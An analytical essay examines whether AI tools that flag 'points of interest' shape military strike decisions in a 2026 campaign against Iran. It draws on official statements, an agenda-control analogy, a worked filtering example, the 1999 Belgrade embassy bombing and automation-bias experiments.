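# Whether AI tools that only flag points of interest still shape military strike decisions

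## The claim that AI finds points of interest and people choose the targets

Modern armed forces gather more satellite imagery, drone video and intercepted communications than their analysts can review, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the material. Such software is a decision-support system if it sorts, summarises or recommends for a person who decides, and does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human action. A public dispute over how much this difference matters in practice arose after 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran. US forces used AI tools throughout the campaign.

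The wording of the dispute comes from Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. On 6 March, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reported what he had told Bloomberg. Hawkins said AI helps analysts narrow down what they need to look at by generating "points of interest", and that it does the first screening of incoming data so people can focus on analysis and verification. He said the tools do not replace leaders or "make targeting decisions", and that target selection follows a strict legal process involving commanders. He would not name the tools or their suppliers.

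A point of interest is an item that software has flagged for an analyst to examine, before anyone has proposed attacking it. Target nomination is the later, formal proposal to consider a place, object or person for attack. At final approval, an authorised person accepts or rejects a proposed strike. In effect, Hawkins claims that the software works at a stage far removed from the use of a weapon, and that people choose the targets in between.

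Other officials and the main supplier made similar statements over the next eight weeks. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, released a video on 11 March. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that he promised "Humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, and praised tools that turn hours or days of work into seconds. Palantir, an American company, builds the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine sensor data, AI detections and targeting workflows. Around the end of March, Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British and European business, called Maven a "support tool" in a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished. He said a human always "makes the ultimate decision" and added, "That's the current set-up." The BBC asked him about commanders, short of time, who might have their officers rubber-stamp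 the output. Mosley replied that this was a question for his military customers, since they decide who gets to make which decision. In early April, President Donald Trump told Time magazine that he would not allow AI to take lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

At a hearing on 30 April, senators struggled to get a plain promise from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about human control of strikes (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). He first told Senator Mike Rounds that there is "a human in the loop", meaning that a person has to act before the process can move on to a strike. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked whether there would always be one, Hegseth answered that "humans make decisions" and that this was how the department operates. The chairman suggested that this meant yes, but Hegseth said the answer was "we follow the law". He said "AI is not making lethal decisions"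 only after Rosen told him that people want to know AI will not make such decisions. Earlier in the hearing, he had named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives US forces an advantage.

These statements overlap but make slightly different claims. Hawkins was talking about selection, while Cooper and Mosley were talking about the "final" or "ultimate" decision, which a person can make about a list that he or she did not help draw up. Cooper's promise also covers the future, whereas Mosley described a present arrangement and Hegseth, when pressed to say "always", kept to the present tense.

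Accounts also differ on what the software gives commanders. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report of May 2026, Lyngaas cites several people familiar with the operations who said that AI tools flagged potential targets for commanders to strike. That is much closer to nominating targets than to flagging points of interest. The BBC reports that Maven recommends targets and suggests how much force to use. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns on the subject, quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, calling the military campaign the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI. Sankar has a reason to emphasize the software's role because his company sells it, while Mosley had a reason to play it down because he was being questioned about mistaken strikes.

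Some of the gap may reflect different tools. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the level of automation varies between targeting tasks and that it remains unclear how much human oversight there was of the AI functions used in Iran. "Points of interest" is probably a fair name for the screening Hawkins had in mind, but it is too narrow to describe everything AI did in the campaign.

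### How a strike is prepared

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) divides the preparation of a strike into six steps, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. RUSI separately lists the targeting tasks for which militaries use AI tools. It does not link these tasks to Joshi's steps, so the matches in the right-hand column below are approximate.

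| Step | What people do | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A commander asks for options in a particular scenario | Drafting and comparing courses of action |
| Target database | An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, together with no-strike lists | Combining intelligence sources; spotting, classifying and tracking objects and people |
| Weapons | A "weaponeer" matches targets with the munitions available | Matching weapons and aircraft to targets; estimating collateral damage |
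| Legal advice | A lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail | Supplying the damage estimates on which the advice draws |
| Planning | The strategy and plans directorate turns the database into a war plan | Modelling, testing and ranking courses of action |
| Orders | Operations staff issue air tasking orders to units | Assigning and synchronising aircraft and fires |

Hawkins's points of interest are used to build the target database. Analysts review what the software has flagged and decide what to record as a possible target. They also keep the no-strike list, a register of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack without special clearance. At this stage, the software can wrongly flag something as military (a false positive) or fail to flag something that is military (a false negative).

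The later steps also involve software. Defense One describes Maven's three core functions as generating targets, matching munitions with them, and assessing the damage afterwards. Drone Wars UK, citing Military Times, writes that Maven also produces automated legal justifications for each strike, so military lawyers may be reading machine-drafted text. That report is second-hand, and it does not show whether the lawyers rely on the drafts or rewrite them.

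Joshi's sequence does not list final approval separately, but it must come before the orders reach the units. By then, analysts have examined some items and not others, planners have ranked what was left, and somebody has attached a weapon and a damage estimate to each proposal. The person who approves sees the resulting option set, which is the targets or courses of action presented for a decision. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described his own work similarly at the April hearing. Asked about a different operation, the strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the military's job is "to show the range of options" with their risks and then to pass down the orders. So staff shaped what their superiors could choose from long before they had AI.

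The six steps best fit deliberate targets, which staff select and vet in advance. Dynamic targets, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter, are found and struck while operations are under way. Before the launcher moves again, someone still has to identify it, check the surroundings against the no-strike list, choose a weapon and approve the attack. Time-saving tools are most useful under this pressure, which also makes slow checks hardest to keep up. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor at Centcom, said in April 2026 that the command had built a system with which it could "dynamically prosecute" more than a thousand targets a day, as Lyngaas reported. It is unclear from that phrase how many of those targets staff would have vetted beforehand.

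### Deciding, influencing and checking

People who argue about AI in targeting often run three questions together:

- Does the software decide what to strike?
- Does the software influence what people decide to strike?
- Does the final approval work as a check, so that a bad proposal would be likely to fail there?

Hawkins, Cooper and Hegseth said that AI does not decide what to strike, and the reporting on the campaign gives little reason to doubt them. The RUSI researchers, who are uneasy about the pace of the strikes, agree that algorithms do not simply turn raw data into finished, approved targets.

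That answer can be true even if the tools influence which targets people choose. An editor who reads only the ten manuscripts that an assistant picked from a pile of five hundred alone decides what to publish, but might have chosen a different book if another assistant had picked the ten. The officials' praise for the tools implies some influence of this kind. Hawkins said that the tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster", and Cooper used nearly the same words. Saving time alone might not affect the choice of targets, but if the tools make decisions smarter, they have changed at least some of those decisions.

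Flagging points of interest can improve strike decisions by influencing them, and the military's case for these systems rests on that influence. General Joseph Votel, who led Centcom from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose (2026) that his command was often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts. He favours AI in target selection because software gets through large amounts of data much faster than people do. If the unread material included a sign that a warehouse had become a clinic, software that flagged it to an analyst would influence the decision for the better. The same system could also raise the concern held at RUSI, that people and machines work at such different speeds that the technology ends up driving human decisions instead of enabling them.

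Whether the approval works as a check is a third question, separate from who decides and how much the software influences the choice. A careful approver could catch the errors in a list that software had heavily shaped, and a careless one could approve human analysts' mistakes even if the software had almost no influence. Each question needs different evidence. Rules and system permissions show who decides. Measuring influence requires comparing what people choose with and without the software's list, which is easier in a laboratory than in a war. Records of how often approvers say no, how long they take, and what they can see beyond the proposal itself would help show whether the approval works as a check.

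Critics of the US position focus most on the human approval of targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 human-rights groups, argues that decision-support systems leave only a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out, as Manson reported. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told the BBC that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that targets are not civilian. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* also raises the risk that officers reviewing targets will come to rely too much on the system.

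That danger is usually called automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output that deserves trust. If, for example, four in five of a detector's flags were correct, an analyst with automation bias might pass on every flag unchecked, including the wrong ones, while an analyst with algorithm aversion might reject them all and lose four good leads for every bad one avoided. Knowing that a human reviews the flags is not enough to tell which of these errors, if either, the reviewer is making. Advocates of stricter limits therefore ask for more than a person in the loop. They call for "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have real and informed influence over the use of force, though the term has no agreed legal definition.

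Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that someone is always accountable for the result, but that person may not have been in a position to notice that a proposal was wrong. A Pentagon official told CNN that whoever operates an AI tool, together with the commanders above that person, must answer for using it lawfully, and that this responsibility does not lie "within the software itself". Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it. An approver who knows where the intelligence came from has a much better basis for answering that question than one who sees only a finished entry on a list.

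The importance of the human approval also depends on what else people still do in the process. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported for the defence publisher Janes on conversations with Palantir representatives in May. She found that parts of the company's platform can run automatically to the point where a human operator approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on over a phone or tablet link. A person still makes the decision in such an arrangement, so Hegseth's sentence about lethal decisions would remain true. But preventing a mistaken strike would then depend mostly on that one approval and on how much the soldier can find out before giving it.

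## How a filtered list can change a decision that a person still makes

Software can affect which targets a commander approves without making any decision itself, because it affects which places the commander considers. A filter flags some of what the sensors have covered and leaves out the rest. Analysts draw target nominations from the flagged items, and the commander approves targets from those nominations. The commander can reject a nomination but, however careful they are, can't approve a target that the filter didn't flag.

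The filter limits all of a commander's options only where analysts work from the flags alone. Where other sources, such as informants' tips, also feed the target database, a commander can still learn of a site that the filter did not flag.

The limit matters more for false negatives than for false positives. The approver can reject something the software flagged by mistake, but won't see what it failed to flag, however careful the final review. False negatives can harm civilians as well as cause the attacker to miss military sites. If software fails to flag the signs that a warehouse has become a clinic, the approver will receive a file that still describes it as a warehouse.

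Researchers often distinguish tools that process intelligence from tools that propose action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, consider target nomination the more fraught use, because people may hand over the judgement about who lives or dies, but they note that both kinds of system can make the same mistakes. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, writes that tools which gather and display battlefield data sharpen a commander's awareness, while tools which suggest courses of action reshape "the decision space". This distinction blurs because planners cannot propose acting on something analysts never noticed, so a tool that only directs attention also narrows the later decision.

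### A worked example

In an invented example, a region contains 10,000 sites, of which 200 are military. A filter catches 90% of the military sites and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which produces 180 correct flags and 490 false ones. Only 27% of the flags are correct, because other sites outnumber military ones by 49 to 1.

A careful reviewer and a hurried one both approve 95% of the true flags, but the careful reviewer approves 10% of the false ones and the hurried reviewer approves 50%. The table also includes the careful reviewer working with a stricter filter, which catches 80% of the military sites and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

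| Filter and reviewer | True and false flags | Military sites approved | Other sites approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Military sites not approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser filter, careful reviewer | 180 and 490 | 171 | 49 | 22% | 29 |
| Looser filter, hurried reviewer | 180 and 490 | 171 | 245 | 59% | 29 |
| Stricter filter, careful reviewer | 160 and 98 | 152 | about 10 | 6% | 48 |

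The careful reviewer applies the same standard with both filters but approves different strikes. The stricter filter prevents strikes on about 39 non-military sites, but also on 19 military sites that the reviewer would otherwise have approved. Whoever chose the filter made that tradeoff before the reviewer looked at any sites.

The ratio of wrong approvals to right ones is the product of three factors:

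(other sites ÷ military sites) × (filter's false-flag rate ÷ its catch rate) × (reviewer's approval rate for false flags ÷ approval rate for true flags)

For the looser filter and the careful reviewer, this gives 49 × 0.056 × 0.105, or about 0.29, which matches the ratio of 49 wrong approvals to 171 right ones. Halving the filter's factor reduces this ratio as much as halving the reviewer's, but a promise that a human will review every target concerns only the reviewer's factor.

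The example assumes that the reviewer's error rates stay fixed, which favors the stricter filter. The false flags that pass a strict filter are probably the sites that look most military, so a reviewer would find them harder to reject. But the careful reviewer would have to approve about 44% of them before the share of wrong approvals rose back to 22%.

### Ranking, labels, missing context and time

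If analysts have time for only 300 of the 670 flags, they will probably start at the top, so the ranking acts as a second filter. If the order were random, the first 300 flags would include about 81 of the 180 military sites that the first filter caught. That number could be higher or lower depending on how well the ranking separates military sites from false flags. The sites further down would still be in the system, so an official could truthfully say that the software had not removed them, even if no analyst had read them.

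Labels and scores affect how people judge the entries they do read. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story made with the AI Now Institute to warn about such systems, follows an analyst in an imaginary war. Algorithms score residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and the system classifies anyone with a seven or above as a member. A man named Christo scores a seven, so he would not have been classified as a member if the cut-off had been eight. The analyst must confirm or reject his rating, which is a different task from working out who he is. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a cut-off can turn a doubtful estimate into a category.

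An accurate number can also mislead. The looser filter in the worked example catches 90% of military sites, but a reviewer who saw "90%" beside a flag could easily think the flag had a 90% chance of being right, when the true figure is 27%. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents its recommendations can predispose people to accept them, even when people make the entire decision. Experiments can test how strongly people rely on such advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports one that compared help from an algorithm with help from a human analyst.

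Information omitted from a target file can matter as much as the information it highlights. Human staff work before the 2003 invasion of Iraq provides an example. The Robb-Silberman Commission, which examined American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, compared the President's daily briefs with the longer estimate given to Congress and found that the underlying intelligence was not "markedly different", according to the passage reproduced by the American Presidency Project. But the briefs' headlines and repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. A target file can mislead in the same way if it lists five indicators without showing that all five came from one intercepted phone.

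The number of flags affects how much time an analyst can spend judging each one. The analyst in the Airwars story has three minutes to review Christo's file and skips some of the evidence. At that pace, one person would need 33.5 hours to review the looser filter's 670 flags. If the stricter filter were used, that person could spend nearly eight minutes on each of its 258 flags in the same time. The careful reviewer and the hurried one in the table could therefore be the same person working at different speeds, partly because of the filter.

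US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force. That averages one every 86 seconds, though reviewers could have had longer for each target, since many people can review at once and staff may have vetted some targets long before. Brennan credits the software with real advantages but argues that analysts must still know when to question its recommendations. Drinkall proposes a similar standard, "meaningful human deliberation", which requires that operators can compare and criticise the proposals, with enough time and knowledge of the system's limits to do more than passively accept them.

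### The parallel with agenda control

Political scientists have long studied how people can influence a vote without casting the deciding ballot. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that scholars who looked only at open decisions missed half of the subject, because a group can also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up. They criticized, among other work, Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, in which Dahl measured influence by how often someone successfully started a policy over opposition or vetoed one.

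The careful reviewer in the worked example would look powerful on Dahl's measure, having rejected 450 of 670 flags. A high rejection rate is good evidence that a reviewer takes the flagged items seriously, but it is no evidence about the 9,330 unflagged sites, which include the 20 military sites that the filter missed.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this kind of power mathematically in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, using local referendums on public spending. An official proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback level that the official does not control. The model assumes that the official wants the largest budget that can pass.

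Suppose one voter decides the result, wants to spend 100, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. This voter will accept any proposal up to 120 if the fallback is 80, and up to 200 if the fallback is zero. Nobody has forced or deceived the voter. The official making the proposal gains more as the fallback gets worse, but the gain depends on what Romer and Rosenthal call "barriers to entry", which prevent others from proposing alternatives.

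An approver also weighs a strike against what will happen if they reject it. If the only choices shown are to hit a launcher now or lose it, the approver may accept weaker evidence than if the screen also offered keeping a drone overhead for another hour. The option to wait may be missing because it was unavailable, or only because nobody built the software to suggest it.

The analogy fails in an important respect because Romer and Rosenthal's official has a goal, knows what the voters want and chooses the proposal accordingly, but a filter has no preferences. Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that predictions about agenda control require specifying the agenda setter's preferences, and that the original model imposes an "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The theory therefore cannot predict which way a filter will push the choice of targets, and only testing the filter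 can show that. The voters in the model also know what they are voting on, whereas an approver may be unsure whether a building is military, so a filter can affect what the approver believes as well as what the approver can choose.

People with their own preferences shape the filter. Engineers choose the training data, commanders may set the threshold, and suppliers want their product to look useful. They can influence a strike decision without intending any particular strike. Bachrach and Baratz allowed for a subtle form of domination in which the dominant "are not conscious of it themselves", though they had an unchallenged human elite in mind. The comparison helps explain how the choice is structured, but critics go too far if they use it to suggest that the software has an agenda.

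### Human staffs also filter

No commander has ever seen all the raw intelligence, and junior analysts have always decided which photographs to pass up. A defender of the present arrangement can raise this as an objection, but the option-set argument applies to those analysts as well. Romer and Rosenthal also found an advantage in controlled agendas, which appear to reduce the effort of reaching a decision.

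Human filtering can also fail in the way that critics of AI fear. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav government body. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that it was the only target the CIA selected in the campaign, and that the Pentagon and NATO did virtually all the strike planning. The CIA had identified the wrong building, and its director (1999) wrote in a message to staff a week after the bombing that the Defense Department's "extensive process" to validate, check and approve targets had not caught the error.

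The checkers were looking for the embassy in the wrong place. It had moved in 1996, but a 1997 map still showed it in old Belgrade and marked an unidentified building at the new address, as an official explained in USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*. Officials relied on intelligence databases to correct outdated maps, but these did not record the move either. The wrong label had passed from one stage to the next, and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre later testified that "no one thought it was the Chinese embassy" (*Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, 1999). According to the official account the United States gave China in June 1999, an intelligence officer had doubted before the strike that the building was the directorate's headquarters, but the bombing went ahead.

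The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade weakens any claim that AI created the problem, but it also helps show how software can add scale. The CIA nominated one target in 78 days. In *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, Tenet (1999) told Congress that the agency's officers had no procedural guidelines for nominating targets. A filter can apply one procedure to 10,000 sites in an afternoon. Applying a consistent procedure is better than having none, but a single fault in it can produce many bad nominations.

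Suppose the filter mistakes grain depots with rows of parked lorries for military supply depots. It would flag every such depot in the region, and a reviewer who saw thirty similar flags might take the resemblance for a pattern of enemy activity. A hundred analysts working separately would also make mistakes, but probably about different sites. But engineers who find the filter's fault can correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder to do with a hundred analysts. Whether the repeated error is better or worse than scattered ones depends on how soon someone finds it, and during a fast campaign that may be after the strikes.

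### Who sets the criteria, and who can look elsewhere

Commanders may reply that the filter only applies criteria they chose. For example, Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that users of MetaConstellation, its platform for combining data from satellites and other sensors, can define the rules that trigger a notification. The reply is strong where commanders do choose the criteria. In the worked example, the threshold greatly affects the outcome, so a commander who picks the stricter filter has exercised real control over it.

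Choosing well, however, requires knowing how the filter performs where forces are using it. In a neighbouring region with 10,000 sites, 50 of them military, the looser filter and the same careful reviewer would approve about 43 military sites and 50 others, so 54% of the approvals would be wrong even though the threshold had not changed. A commander who had seen good results in the first region would have no reason to expect this without an estimate of how many military sites the second contained.

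A commander can set a cut-off of seven without knowing why one person scored a seven and another a four, because a system that learns from data finds its own patterns for scoring people. A commander can at least ask a junior analyst to explain a judgement, though the explanation may be incomplete. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which examines moral responsibility for civilian harm caused by human-AI teams, argues that a person would need to audit an AI system's steps and reasoning before they could vouch for its output.

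System designers can make recommendations easier to check. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a system that would attach a justification to every recommendation, which people could trace to the data behind it. A person would also have to approve any recommendation affecting weapons. The approver could then see, for example, that five indicators came from one phone. But the justifications would cover only what the system recommended, so the approver would have nothing to read about a site it left out.

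Analysts may be able to search for sites the tool has not flagged themselves. Palantir claims that MetaConstellation's users can ask it questions in ordinary language. If analysts do search beyond the flagged sites, the filter no longer keeps other sites out of consideration. Agenda power depends on that exclusion, so the strict form of the option-set argument no longer applies.

An analyst who searches outside the list needs to know where to look. The looser filter leaves 9,330 sites unflagged, of which 20, or about one in 467, are military. Opening those files at random, at three minutes each, would take about 23 hours for each military site found. Searching outside the list is practical mainly when another source suggests a place to start, and a query that runs on the same processed data may miss the same sites the filter missed. The ability to search also adds few options unless someone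 has the duty and the time to use it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) draws attention to the gap between what AI systems can do and the rules for how people use them.

### Useful influence and independent checks

A filter that had no influence on decisions would not be worth buying, and the most persuasive defence of these tools is that their influence can spare civilians. In the worked example, a reviewer without a filter would have to read all 10,000 files, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each. If the careful reviewer's error rates stayed the same, the reviewer would approve 190 military sites and 980 others, so 84% of the approvals would be wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ordinary houses and shops are easier to dismiss than the lookalikes that a filter passes on. Even so, a filter can plainly spare civilians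 by keeping most of their buildings out of the approval process.

Experiments outside the military support the general point. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied systems that narrow the possible labels for an item to a shorter list, from which a person must choose. Such systems raise people's average accuracy. An earlier paper, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), reports from a large study with human subjects that limiting experts' choices in this adaptive way improved their performance.

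A filtered list can also cause what Straitouri and colleagues call counterfactual harm, in which someone who would have found the right answer alone fails with the system's help. This must happen if the right label is missing from the list. They designed a method for keeping the frequency of this harm below a level that the user chooses, and data from two human-subject studies showed a trade-off between harm and accuracy. Their results give some support to both sides of the argument about targeting, because narrowing the choice can make people more accurate on average and still cause mistakes that they would not otherwise have made.

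Armed forces would find that trade-off much harder to manage than the researchers did, because the researchers knew the correct label for every item and could count the failures. In a war, nobody has a reliable list of the 200 military sites, and if a missile destroys a building that the filter wrongly flagged, investigators may never examine it. The filter's influence is easier to defend when the force tests the filter on sites whose use is already known and reviewers have some way to discover that a flag is wrong.

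That second condition depends on independent sources of information. Suppose another careful reviewer checks the first one's 220 approvals using separate evidence, and their errors are unrelated. The second review would leave about 162 military sites and 5 others, cutting the share of wrong approvals from 22% to 3%. If the second reviewer sees the same file, the same score and the same outdated database, both may make identical mistakes, and all 49 wrong approvals could pass both reviews. The Belgrade target went through several offices, but the databases they relied on shared the same gap. An AI platform that merges many feeds into one picture can help people notice when sources disagree if it keeps the sources separate and shows the disagreement. If every reviewer sees only the merged result, adding reviewers may do little to reduce errors.

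## Experiments and accidents: what people do with machine advice about targets

In the worked example, the careful reviewer approved 10% of the false flags and the hurried reviewer approved 50%, but neither rate came from observing anyone. In experiments where an adviser gave an opinion about a simulated target, participants gave up their own answer for the adviser's at rates from 4% to 67%. The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things, and probably also because only some participants could check the advice.

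### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports an experiment on future US Army officers by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at the West Point military academy, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Each cadet had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail.

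After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and the time limit was ten or seven seconds. After a cadet answered, an adviser usually offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of them 25 or younger with some university education.

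| Measure | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

In the easier rounds, participants could still see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. The 3.9% and 9.0% look low partly because the AI was right in about half of those rounds, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The last row covers only the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but the cadets'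 rate is imprecise because they followed wrong advice in only 20 of these rounds.

The figures for how often people changed their answers are less certain. The paper's tables give 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust in algorithms was better calibrated than the public's, meaning closer to what the advice deserved. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in training, and whether the adviser was a machine or a person hardly mattered to them. Neither description made much difference to the public. The "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong just as often as the other, although preferring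 a tested adviser is sensible. An officer who hears that a targeting tool has passed its trials may likewise rely on it even where it performs worse than it did in the trials.

Good calibration also means accepting correct advice, and here the cadets had no advantage. The researchers recorded algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. These figures are probably much too high. Since the advice was right only about half the time, they would mean that people rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The cadets' count, 516, is also roughly the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer.

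It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. They were much better at the task. The public barely beat the 50% expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. But the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI explain it, though in the same analysis a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets also answered three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were volunteers taking a survey of about twelve minutes, with no combat pressure, and none was yet an officer. The researchers call for similar tests on non-commissioned officers and on officers later in their careers.

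### Does knowing about AI help?

The idea that education protects people comes from the larger survey that supplied the public sample. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and scored their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% as scores rose, and then fell to 16% for those with the highest.

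Horowitz and Kahn liken this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their account, complete newcomers are wary of the algorithm, people with some knowledge trust it too readily, and those who know most are better at telling when to question it. If that is right, a brief introduction to AI could leave an operator more prone to automation bias than no introduction. But the survey compared different people at one point in time and didn't test the effect of teaching them about AI.

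Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer did not necessarily mean relying too much on the advice. A more useful measure is the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. However, few people were at the expert end of the curve. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions completely right, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

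### Advice that people cannot check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people often gave way to a machine. In their simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian ally symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each participant repeated this sequence 12 times.

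To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. When it disagreed with them, 135 undergraduates in a laboratory reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3% of the time. They reversed their decision about whether to kill at similar rates, 61.9% in the laboratory and 66.7% online.

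Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online. In rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8% in the laboratory and to 41.3% online, worse than a coin toss. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement gave them no information. An approver who already suspects a building could likewise become more confident when a machine agrees, without any new evidence.

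A humanlike appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of the identifications contested by a talking humanoid and 65.1% of those contested by a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. This similarity makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which usually appears on a screen. But participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back.

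Holbrook's rates cover only disagreements, whereas the West Point rates include rounds in which the adviser agreed. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so the West Point tables imply that the cadets changed their minds in at most 28% of disagreements and the public in at most 46%, both still lower than Holbrook's rates. One likely reason is that people identifying aircraft could compare the picture with a guide, at least in the easier rounds. People in the drone task had only their memory of a symbol, and nothing in the reappearing photograph could show them that the robot was wrong. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but they suggest that a final approval is a better check when the approver can examine the evidence behind a recommendation.

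Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to resemble real military identification, and they did not recruit military personnel. They also did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their results cannot show whether people defer more to machines than to other people.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot advisers with human ones. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in command exercises with one or the other. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers involved to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant letting more civilians die. After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians,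 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 ended up back at their first answer.

The study was small and tested a moral choice, where no fact could show that the adviser was wrong. But both it and the West Point experiment found little difference between the effects of machine and human advice, which weakens any claim that software sways military users more than human advisers do. Software's influence could still matter more in practice, because one system can advise far more people than one analyst can.

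### More accurate tools and less careful users

Better software should make fewer mistakes, but people may become worse at catching those that remain. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. A plausible explanation is that people stop looking for mistakes they rarely see.

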